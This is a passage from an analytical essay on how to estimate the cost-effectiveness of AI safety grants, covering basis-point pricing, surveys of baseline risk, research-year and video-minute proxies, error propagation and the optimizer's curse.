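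Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion for a specific package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. At $7 million per life and a steep discount rate of 7%, that reduction in risk is worth at least $646 billion to the United States. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so their case, like Jones's, doesn't depend on future generations.

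They defend the 0.1 points by asking readers to picture a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it restates the estimate without adding evidence. The implied price is $40 billion per basis point, or $8 billion if the package removes the 0.5 points they consider more realistic. Both prices cover the whole package, of which they allot AI at most $10 billion, so neither is a price for AI safety. Both also refer to catastrophic rather than existential risk.

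Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if its probability is as low as the estimates associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They compare a future with risky AI to one in which the yearly payment makes a good outcome certain. They call the present underinvestment "colossal", but that follows only if real spending can remove a decent share of the risk.

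### How readers go wrong

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's result to estimate a funding gap. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) The post compares a range of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year with global safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024, and concludes that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. Both figures are questionable. Coefficient alone reports $168 million for 2024, and the post gives the top of Jones's range as 8% of GDP, which would be about $2.3 trillion rather than $1.5 trillion.

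A commenter objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for about $5,000 each, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. This is a good objection for a donor who could give to either cause. It is much weaker for a government that already uses figures near $10 million for its own citizens in road safety and pollution rules, and Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers. Shulman and Thornley warn advocates against counting all future generations when they value a project and then judging it by the government's ordinary threshold. Almost any project would pass that test, and voters wouldn't accept the spending.

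Other mistakes are arithmetic. Sempere reports that Rethink Priorities' default settings give a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, "or 1 basis point for $1.6M to $4M". But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. Forum comments on Rethink's model give the same 0.6% and the same cost, which suggests that he copied the inputs correctly and made the error in the division. The error matters because the published price is below $5.4 million, the threshold at which he advises funders to pay enthusiastically. The corrected price is about 5 to 12 times the $26.7 million median from his model of the AI safety community, so by his rules a donor would do better to fund ordinary technical research.

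Even the corrected figure is too favorable to the project. Rethink's settings give the project about a 2.7% chance of having any effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. One commenter noticed that the 0.6% leaves out the harm done when the project backfires. Sempere would object that such settings are too pessimistic, judging by a comment in the same discussion that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3% chance of success. One of the model's builders replied that money may be useless if alignment is very hard and unnecessary if it is easy, and that getting companies and governments to adopt a solution is another obstacle.

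In another case, the arithmetic was right but it was unclear what the money covered. A reader took a report on improving powerful institutions, such as the Executive Office of the US President, to mean that $100 million a year for ten years could lower existential risk by one percentage point, or 100 basis points per billion dollars. He then noticed that the spreadsheet covered a century and that the $100 million a year might be for a single institution. Funding ten institutions for a hundred years would cost $100 billion, which gives one basis point per billion. The report's author replied that the model assumed a single commitment of $100 million to each institution, so the first reading was correct, and urged readers to be very skeptical of the absolute numbers. Zhang would have been happy to pay the first reading's $10 million per basis point if he trusted the estimate, but would have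 leaned against paying $1 billion.

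## Inputs that no study can supply

Correct arithmetic and a clearly stated question would settle some of the disagreement about what it costs to remove a basis point of risk. But every estimate also depends on how much a grant reduces the probability of a catastrophe, which neither can provide and nobody can observe, even long afterwards.

Suppose a funder thinks a grant lowered the risk of existential catastrophe this century from 20% to 19.9%, and a critic thinks it did nothing. If humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, the funder will have given that outcome a probability of 80.1% and the critic 80%, so it favours the funder's view by a factor of about 1.001. The outcome would equally support any other funder who claimed the same reduction, and it would much more strongly support the view that there was never any danger.

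Medical researchers get round this problem by comparing many treated patients with many untreated ones. Sempere points out that nobody can start up several copies of the world and try a different way of reducing the risk in each. Even if someone could, detecting a fall in risk from 20% to 19.9% by the usual standards of a medical trial (5% significance and 80% power) would take about 2.5 million worlds with the grant and as many without it.

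An evaluator could count smaller AI disasters and look for signs that safety work makes them rarer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. But someone would still have to guess how a fall in small disasters relates to the chance of a huge one. Some of the institute's forecasters expect a warning event to prompt protective rules before AI can kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the number of small disasters is a poor guide to the risk of a large one.

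### Trials and cut-offs

Sempere reviews ten ways to judge whether a grant is worth making. He fully recommends two of them, estimating intermediate results and checking a project against thresholds such as his $5.4 million per basis point. He gives a "maybe" to estimating the risk reduction directly. He thinks randomised trials of existential risk are impossible and natural experiments unlikely.

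Trials are more feasible when they measure an outcome closer to the grant. In Sempere's example, an evaluator could compare lobbying efforts at different times and places by whether a law passed. He doubts that this works in practice because most projects are unique or nearly so. Fellowships are the exception, since they take in a new group every year and evaluators can pool the groups. But few organisations that work on existential risk have randomised anything, so an evaluator would have to hope for a natural experiment, where chance has produced something close to randomisation.

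A fellowship's selectors might rank the applicants and accept the top 30. Applicants 30 and 31 are probably about equally good, but only applicant 30 gets the fellowship. If the people just above the cut-off do better over the next few years than the people just below it, the fellowship probably made the difference.

It is difficult to find enough applicants near the acceptance line. Suppose 60% of the narrowly accepted applicants go on to work in AI safety, against 40% of the narrowly rejected. That would be a large effect, yet an evaluator would need about 95 people on each side of the line to detect it reliably. If each round of the fellowship has ten people on each side who are close enough to compare, this takes nine or ten rounds. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. It would be useful to a donor funding a few extra places, but an evaluator would learn little from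 it about the strongest fellows, who may account for most of what the programme achieves.

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only jobs, which are a proxy, a measurable intermediate result that stands in for the reduction in risk. Sempere lists other proxies, such as research papers, research insights, policy engagement and mentoring, each adjusted for quality. Ideally a proxy rises in proportion to what it stands for, so that twice as many good papers means about twice as much risk removed. He advises against scoring projects on a checklist partly because a project with twice the score of another isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

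### Baseline risk

No study can measure the baseline risk either, but people can estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, defining an AI catastrophe as one in which AI directly causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. The median expert estimated a 2% probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

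People who work on existential risk are more worried. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a private meeting on the subject estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, so nearly everyone they asked had already decided that the risk was worth working on. One critic complained that the guests came mostly from a single cluster of opinion. The question was also broader than the institute's, because it included disempowerment, which can happen without anyone dying. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility.

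The views of ordinary AI researchers are harder to determine. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of something like human extinction, or 10% under one of the question's four wordings. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* discusses a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what keeps them up at night, and concludes that existential risk mostly doesn't. Both results can be true, because somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

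Individual estimates differ far more than these medians do. In an earlier forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the 5th percentile of their answers was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

This disagreement affects the value of a grant even among people who agree about what the grant does. One way to express an effect separately from the baseline is as a change in log-odds. The odds of a catastrophe with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Lowering the log-odds by 0.01 cuts the odds by about 1%, so even odds of 1 to 1 become 0.99 to 1. For a change this small,

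reduction in risk ≈ p × (1 − p) × 0.01

which comes to 1 basis point if the baseline is 1%, 25 if it is 50%, and 9 if it is 90%. The same grant looks like this from the positions in the surveys:

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Baseline | Basis points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2% | 2 |
| The same experts, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 10% | 9 |
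| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Something like extinction | 5% | 5 |
| People at the 2026 meeting, median | Extinction or disempowerment | 25% | 19 |
| Least worried person at the meeting | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 5 |
| Most worried person at the meeting | Extinction or disempowerment | 95% | 5 |

The last two people should value this grant equally, even though they disagree sharply about the future. The optimist thinks we will probably be fine without the grant, and the pessimist thinks it probably won't be enough.

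Someone might instead hold the effect constant as a percentage, saying that the grant removes 1% of whatever risk there is. At a baseline of 1% this again gives 1 basis point, but at 90% it gives 90 basis points, ten times the log-odds figure. A pessimist who thinks the problem is almost too hard to solve should find log-odds more natural, because a little extra help would rarely change the outcome. A pessimist who sees a hundred separate and equally likely routes to disaster, one of which the grant would close, may prefer the percentage. So two people who share a 90% baseline and agree that a grant has "a 1% effect" can still differ by a factor of ten on how much risk it removes.

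More surveys would show more precisely what experts believe, but not whether they are right. Forecasters build up a record on questions that get an answer, such as when a major government first blocks the release of an AI model, and a good record is a reason to listen to them. But it is weak support for a probability about 2100, because nobody has a record on questions that far ahead.

### Estimates for a given worldview

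Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in his reply to Trazzi that an evaluator facing this kind of disagreement state some assumptions and then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. The evaluator could group the many possible views into a few clusters and work out what makes sense under each. Nanda considers any estimate that doesn't acknowledge the enormous underlying disagreements "pretty doomed".

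As an example with invented effects, suppose an evaluator thinks that a grant for better security at AI companies would lower the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.01 if AI progress is rapid and by 0.002 if it is slow. With the Forecasting Research Institute's baselines of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow, the grant removes 9 basis points of risk if progress is rapid and 0.4 if it is slow. A donor who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely would expect the grant to remove 3 basis points on average, and a donor who thinks it is 80% likely would expect 7.3. The evaluator doesn't have to know or share either donor's view.

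This improves on a single number because it lets readers who disagree about the speed of AI still argue usefully about the 0.01. The institute's survey also shows that experts can answer conditional questions about the baseline. But people also disagree about how hard alignment is, whether governments will act, and other things. Three yes-or-no disagreements already make eight worldviews, each of which needs its own guess at the grant's effect, and no study can supply those guesses either. Separating the guesses makes them easier to discuss but doesn't give them any more support.

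### Counting research years

Another response is to estimate a proxy instead of the risk itself. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, presented models of programmes that try to bring more people into safety research. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is 2,000 hours of work done today by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity. The work has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, or making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

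Over 60 years, a participant produces

s × a × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt

research years. Here s converts other jobs into scientists: a professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. Ability is a, where 1 is the average in machine learning. The rest can change over time: h is the time spent on research, r the relevance of the subject, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d a discount for later work, and k the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

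The Center gives a simplified example. A $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists, each of whom would otherwise do irrelevant work for the next 60 years. Each has a 1% chance of switching to adversarial robustness because of the programme. With no discounts, the programme adds 0.6 research years per scientist and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

The real programmes come out like this:

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
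|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *For comparison: one talented scientist for a year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
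| *For comparison: one PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for secondary school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

(A trojan is a hidden behaviour that somebody plants in an AI model and can later trigger.)

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates that a party was 170 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist. If the guests were like the scientists in the simplified example, the party would be worth 180 research years, which implies about 300 guests. The Center counted people who stayed for more than five minutes. Allowing for the professors among them raises the total to 400 research years. Allowing for the subjects the guests work on, and for how the party changes those subjects, raises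 it to 2,100. Discounts for time, productivity and people leaving AI then cut it to 150, or half a research year per guest.

The result depends heavily on how much the event changes what guests work on for years afterwards. The Center thinks each of the three conference programmes raises the average relevance of later research by 0.05 to 0.1, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1 and trojan detection is 10. For the party, this is equivalent to moving one to three of the 300 guests into trojan detection when they would otherwise have done nothing relevant. The Center got its figures by asking people in the field for their impressions and adjusting the answers for consistency. It admits this is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after an event with those of a control group.

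Such a comparison is feasible, and it might well find an effect for a fellowship or a long course. It could hardly detect two extra career changes among 300 researchers, many of whom change subjects anyway. In the student models, the Center found that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

Other inputs are just as much a matter of opinion, including how to value later research. In the models, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, because people who enter a small field early can do more to shape it. At that rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, when an undergraduate might be finishing a PhD. Someone else might think research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because it can use better AI models and ideas. On that view, a year of research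 today is worth only 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. Relative to research today, the two views differ by a factor of 26 on the value of the same student's work at that point.

The Center published its code so that others could check it, and reading the code is one of the few ways to find a mistake when nobody can measure the output. One reader was puzzled by the figure of 84 research years for a talented scientist, which starts from one year of work and multiplies it by 10 for exceptional ability and by 10 for relevance, with small discounts. He found that every ability setting in the parameter files was 1, as was the average ability when he printed it out, and asked where the tenfold factor came from. The published 84 clearly includes a factor of 100, so the setting may be somewhere he didn't look. Without the tenfold factor for ability, the scientist would yield about 17 research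 years per million dollars, slightly fewer than the summer course instead of nine times as many.

### Counting minutes of video

Anyone can look up how many views a YouTube video has, so video seems a promising place to start measuring. Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, call their analysis a first attempt at a GiveWell for AI safety. (Austin is Austin Chen of Manifund, and Marcus Abramovitch is one of the people who choose grants on its platform.) Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

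views × length of video × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for an average person, usually between 0.1 and 100, and perhaps a billion for an audience made up only of the US president. Qf measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the evaluator agrees with the message. An evaluator who mainly wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video in favor of pausing AI development, and −1 to one in favor of speeding it up.

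Good channels produce 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality, and promoting existing videos through YouTube's advertising would buy about 8. The top channels were AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, both of which earn money from their videos. Rational Animations, which has the most views but had spent about $4.4 million, came eighth. The ranking depends partly on Abramovitch's choice to subtract a channel's revenue from its costs, which triples the score of Cognitive Revolution, with costs of about $750,000 and revenue of about $500,000.

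The creators soon disputed the figures used to score them. Trazzi, who had asked the $10 million question a week earlier, also makes AI safety videos, and the analysis gave his TikTok clips a score of 18. He replied that it had missed most of his viewing time and had counted $24,000 of costs, though he had worked on his grant for only four weeks, at $2,000 a week. By his figures, the score was 389. Abramovitch refused to change the cost because he counted every creator's unpaid time as a cost, and he thought 13 weeks at $2,000 would be fairer. With Trazzi's viewing figures and 13 weeks of costs, the score is about 120.

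Miles found a similar error in his own entry. The analysis left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile, which make up most of the time people spend watching him. It also used a cost of $1 million for his work, when his grants came to about $300,000. By his count, it underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Most of the cost difference is again unpaid time, but the missing videos account for a factor of about four.

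The creators could spot these errors within days because viewing times and grants are on record. Nobody can correct the 0.05 in the Center's model by checking records.

The choice of unit is harder to correct. Jeff Kaufman, who commented on the analysis, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, though the second produces more viewer minutes. Michael Dickens also suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. When he ranked ten channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, against 36 for the next channel. When he used the geometric mean of views and minutes, the clips came fifth. Abramovitch replied by asking Dickens when he had ever taken action because of a video of a minute or less.

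An evaluator who cares most about action could count the actions a video prompts. The channel Siliconversations, which wasn't in the ranking, made a video solely to get viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A much more expensive Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views, made with the same campaign group, apparently led to far fewer. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers and magazines, surveys people about its articles and videos and reports that 22% of respondents come to see AI as an existential risk and keep that view. Emails and changes of opinion are closer to what donors want than minutes are, but neither is a reduction in risk, and changes of opinion are further from one than emails are. Each measure would also produce a different ranking.

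### What it would take to get back to risk

The Center deliberately measured programmes in research years and did not convert these into basis points. It grants that basis points would make programmes easier to compare, but thinks the conversion requires strong assumptions, while the number of researchers and their subjects are easier to find out. It suggests that a funder could at least stay consistent by fixing an exchange rate between research years and other goods.

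In the worked example from Sempere's community model, 7,500 years of work removed 20 basis points of risk, a rate of 375 years per basis point. If each of those years counts as one quality-adjusted research year, the NeurIPS party removed 0.4 basis points for $5,200, or $13,000 per basis point. If the community's average year is instead as good as a year from the Center's talented scientist, it counts as 84 quality-adjusted research years. Removing a basis point then takes 31,500 quality-adjusted research years, and the party's cost per basis point rises to about $1.1 million.

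Both prices are far below the $5.4 million at which Sempere tells funders to pay eagerly. This doesn't prove the Center wrong, because a party can be a bargain even if a funder couldn't repeat it a thousand times. But a price of $13,000 is a reason to recheck whether those guests really changed what they work on. Without the conversion, 29,000 research years per million dollars is hard to judge because the unit is unfamiliar.

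Measuring grants in research years also leaves out most policy work. The Center acknowledges that its framework gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a donor comparing a fellowship for researchers with one for congressional staff needs a second conversion rate for policy work.

Estimating how much risk a video grant removes takes more steps. A channel that produces 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar would match the median of Sempere's community model, $26.7 million per basis point, if every 5.3 billion such minutes removed one basis point of risk. Hardly anyone will have an intuition about whether they do. Chen was more confident in the ranking than in what one minute is worth, and wondered whether he should have asked grantmakers what they would pay for a minute. Their answers would have given him a price, but only one based on their guesses.

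An evaluator could instead convert in smaller steps, from minutes to people who change career, from those people to research years, and from research years to risk. Even a single step can be very uncertain. When 80,000 Hours compared its videos with its website, it judged that an hour of watching could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading. That is a hundredfold range for converting one proxy into another, even though the organisation has data on both. The charity could still use the result, because even at a three-hundredth the videos cost no more per adjusted hour than other programmes it considers worthwhile. But the comparison informed a decision about reaching readers and viewers, and did not measure how much risk an hour of reading removes.

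### How long an estimate lasts

Even a good estimate may not stay accurate for long, as Claire Zabel warned in her reply to Trazzi. She added that many people think little time is left to influence how AI turns out. If they are right, funders will be able to use an estimate for fewer grants before it goes out of date.

Estimates in this field go out of date quickly. Sempere planned to use the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small AI safety grants, as a benchmark for other projects. He gave up partly because its value varied too much. He thought it might be 0.1 in one year and 10 two years later, in arbitrary units. The fund's managers have since decided to close it. The Center published the model of its summer course after it had already discontinued the course. The YouTube ranking was barely four weeks old when Abramovitch noted that a new AI Species video was doing better than the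 biggest hit in his data.

But Zabel's point counts mainly against slow, expensive studies. An eight-year trial makes little sense for a fellowship that may not exist in three years, but an evaluator can redo a quick estimate whenever something changes. If a policy group's party loses an election, an evaluator with a spreadsheet can lower one input and see how the rest of the estimate changes, while someone who never wrote their view down has to make the same adjustment from memory. Some inputs also last longer than others. An election changes a group's access to government but probably not the quality of its staff.

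An estimate that will soon be out of date can still be worth making if it influences enough money while it is valid. Suppose an analyst costs $150,000 a year and helps a grantmaker spend $30 million, about what Coefficient expects a recruit to move in the first year. If the analysis makes that spending 1% more effective, it is worth $300,000, twice its cost, even if it is useless twelve months later.

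Nobody could confirm the 1% estimate. GiveWell can learn from a new trial that it overrated a charity, then correct both the estimate and the habit of thought that produced it. An AI safety funder who revises a two-year-old estimate of a policy group usually does so because the government has changed, and still won't know whether the original estimate was accurate.

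## How errors multiply and how selection makes them worse

An estimator can work out how uncertain a result should be from the uncertainty in each input, even if the result can never be checked. The product of several guesses can be extremely uncertain even when each guess looks reasonable. Picking the best-looking grant from a list adds a further error, which wouldn't arise if the funder had only one grant to consider.

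### Uncertainty in a product

Suppose an estimator's median guess for some input is 10%, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the true value lies between 2% and 50%. This range is her 50% credible interval. It runs from the median divided by 5 to the median times 5, so we say it has a factor of 5. Estimators often assume such an input has a lognormal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve.

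Multiplying inputs adds their logarithms, and if the errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add too. The factors q₁ to qₙ of the inputs therefore combine into the product's factor Q like this:

(ln Q)² = (ln q₁)² + (ln q₂)² + … + (ln qₙ)²

If every input has the same factor q, this simplifies to Q = q^√n. To compare two grants, the estimator divides one product by the other. That doubles the variance, so the factor for the ratio is Q^√2.

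If each of four inputs has an error factor of 1.3, their product has a factor of 1.7, and the ratio between two grants' estimates has a factor of 2.1. A quarter of the probability lies below the ratio's interval, so a grant that looks 2.1 times as good as another has a 75% chance of being better. If each input has a factor of 5, the product has a factor of 25, and one grant must look 95 times as good as the other to have the same 75% chance.

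| Factor for each of four inputs | Factor for the product | How many times better a grant must look for 75% confidence | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 22 | 200 |
| 5 | 25 | 95 | 88,000 |

For 90% confidence, one grant would have to look 4.1 times better in the first row and 5,700 times better in the last.

Sempere's model of the AI safety community falls somewhere in the middle. If his ranges are 90% intervals, they correspond to factors of about 3 for the risk removed, 2 for the headcount, and 1.2 each for yearly cost and years worked. The formula combines these into a factor of 3.8, so one of two organisations assessed this way would have to look 6.5 times better than the other. These ranges cover only one person's stated uncertainty, and people disagree with each other far more. Answers on AI extinction in the forecasting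 tournament ran from one in a million to 37%, which corresponds to a factor of about 14 for the baseline risk alone.

Because the squares of the logarithms of the error factors add, the most uncertain input dominates. In Sempere's model, the risk removed accounts for two thirds of the variance. Knowing everyone's salary and career length exactly would only reduce the overall error factor from 3.8 to 3.7. In his GovAI chain, the guess at GovAI's own effect accounts for about 60% of the variance.

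Breaking a question into parts therefore helps only if the estimator knows the parts much better than the whole. If an overall guess is uncertain by a factor of 10, splitting it into four inputs improves it only if each input is uncertain by a factor of less than about 3.2.

The square root in the formula also depends on some guesses being too high and others too low, but an estimator who likes an organisation may be too generous at every step. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the factor is q^n, which is 2.9 for four inputs with q = 1.3 and 625 for four with q = 5. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the factors are 2.3 and 160. But an error in an input that two grants share cancels when the estimator compares them.

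A missing step does more damage than a badly estimated one. Suppose a research project reduces risk only if companies adopt its results, which has a 20% chance. If the estimator forgets this step, her estimate will be five times too high. If she had included it with an uncertainty of a factor of 5, the credible interval would have widened from a factor of 25 to a factor of 37. So forgetting a step makes the project look more effective and the estimate look more precise. Forgetting a second way the project could help makes the estimate too low, and the credible interval doesn't reflect that error either.

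### The mean and the median

A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. The ratio of the mean to the median is e^(σ²/2), where σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, equals ln Q divided by 0.674. The last column of the table shows this ratio. It is important because a donor who wants to remove as much risk as possible on average should care about the mean.

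Suppose a grant's median effect is to remove one microdoom. If the four inputs have factors of 1.3, the mean is 1.35 microdooms and the difference hardly matters. If they have factors of 5, the mean is 88,000 microdooms, or 8.8 percentage points of existential risk, even though the median is still one microdoom. Half of this mean comes from outcomes in which the grant removes over seven billion microdooms. The estimate gives these outcomes a combined probability below one in a million, but they can't happen at all, because even certain doom is only a million microdooms.

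The obvious fix is to cap the effect at the baseline risk. With a cap of 20%, the mean falls from 88,000 microdooms to about 2,200, and with a cap of 2% it falls to about 690. Nearly half of the 2,200 comes from a 0.5% chance that the grant removes the entire 20% risk. The mean therefore depends on whether that chance is 0.5% or 0.005%, and hardly anyone has a considered opinion on which is right.

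The shape of the tail can matter as much as its length. Sempere's simulation gave a mean cost of about $94 billion per basis point, with a 90% range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. A lognormal distribution with the same 90% range would have a mean of about $340 million. Two people could agree on that range and still differ by a factor of 270 on the mean because they assumed different tails.

The same problem is harder to see in a chain of single numbers. Multiplying the medians of lognormal inputs gives the median of the product, while multiplying their means gives the mean of the product if the errors are independent. For an input with a factor of 5, the mean is 17 times the median, so an estimator who gives a "best guess" needs to say whether it is a mean or a median.

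### Why the winner disappoints

The estimates so far have been uncertain, but as likely to be too low as too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect that option to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the grant with the highest estimate A and the grant that is truly best B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most as high as B's. So the overestimate of A is at least as large as the overestimate of B:

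estimate of A − value of A ≥ estimate of B − value of B

The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and the errors don't affect which grant is truly best. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more. That average is zero only if the highest estimate always belongs to a grant that is truly best and errors don't affect which grant has the highest estimate.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options and the size of the errors. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. For grants, it makes sense to measure errors in orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, the top-rated of ten equally good grants typically looks about 35 times too good (10^1.54),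 and the top-rated of 500 looks about a thousand times too good.

The winner's estimate is most inflated when the options are equally good. When their true values differ, the best option wins more often and needs less luck to do so. Smith and Winkler's example has three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. For grants with errors of one order of magnitude, this could mean values of 1, 10 and 100. The funder picks the best grant 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, or a factor of about 3.5. The paper originally gave 0.22, a factor of only 1.7. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed out an error that they traced to their simulation.

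Now suppose that the logarithms of ten grants' true values also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The table shows the winner's estimated value and its typical true value, as multiples of an ordinary grant's value.

| Error, in orders of magnitude | How good the winner looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 24 |
| 1 | 150 | 12 |
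| 2 | 2,800 | 4.9 |

As the errors grow, the grant with the highest estimate tends to have a higher estimated value but a lower true value. A funder that cut its errors from two orders of magnitude to one would typically choose a grant 2.5 times as good, so careful evaluation can be worth paying for even if its only visible effect is lower estimates.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on the same problem independently, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is excessive optimism about the result. The decision itself may be fine. If all ten estimates are equally reliable, the funder should still pick the highest, and the exaggeration does no harm if the money has to go to one of the ten.

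Selection does harm when the funder compares the winner with something outside the list. Suppose the best of ten proposals seems to remove a basis point of risk for $1 million, far below Sempere's lower threshold of $5.4 million. If the ten were about equally good and the errors were one order of magnitude, the real cost is more like $35 million. That is above the $26.7 million median for the AI safety community as a whole, so the funder might do better to keep the money for the next round.

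A funder can also pick the wrong project when some estimates are less reliable than others, because a speculative project's value is more likely to be hugely overestimated. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, who found that the top performer may be a poor choice when extreme performance is a sign of unreliability. The commenter worries that this applies to comparing AI safety research, whose value is very uncertain, with cash transfers to poor people, whose short-term benefits are well understood.

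The curse is weaker when grants share their errors. If an evaluator overestimates the baseline risk, every safety grant looks too good, but their ranking doesn't change. If half of the error variance is common to all ten equally good grants, selection makes the winner look 12 times too good instead of 35. The shared error can still raise or lower all ten estimates together.

Funding several of the top grants instead of one reduces the overestimate, but it remains large. With ten equally good grants and independent errors of one order of magnitude, the top three still look about 12 times too good on average. The curse also affects funders who rank proposals by gut feeling, because they make errors too and tend to choose proposals they have overrated.

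### Shrinking an estimate

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell proposed this for donations in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

Karnofsky's simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. It treated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with a single five-star review scored 3.78, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. The average score acts as a prior, an estimate of the beer's quality before anyone has reviewed it, and each review moves the score further from it.

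Grants don't come with a count of reviews, so the formula uses variances instead. Let the prior be a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and let the error in the estimate x have standard deviation t. Then

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with more weight on the one with the smaller variance. If the prior mean is zero, the formula reduces to x × s²/(s² + t²).

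To apply this to grants, we can score each one by the base-10 logarithm of its value relative to an ordinary grant. An ordinary grant then scores 0, one ten times as good scores 1, and one 100 times as good scores 2. Suppose grants really differ by one order of magnitude and estimates err by two. The estimate then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A grant that seems 100 times as good as an ordinary one has its score cut from 2 to 0.4, which corresponds to being about 2.5 times as good.

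The adjustment can reverse a ranking. Suppose a well-understood grant looks 30 times better than an ordinary one, with an error of half an order of magnitude, and a speculative grant looks 1,000 times better, with an error of two orders of magnitude. With the same prior, the adjusted estimate is 15 times better for the well-understood grant and 4 times better for the speculative one.

These adjusted figures are medians, though, and the speculative grant has a much longer upper tail. If the distributions are lognormal, its mean is 33, compared with 26 for the well-understood grant. A donor who wants the highest mean would still choose the speculative grant, but only because of its upper tail, which nobody knows much about.

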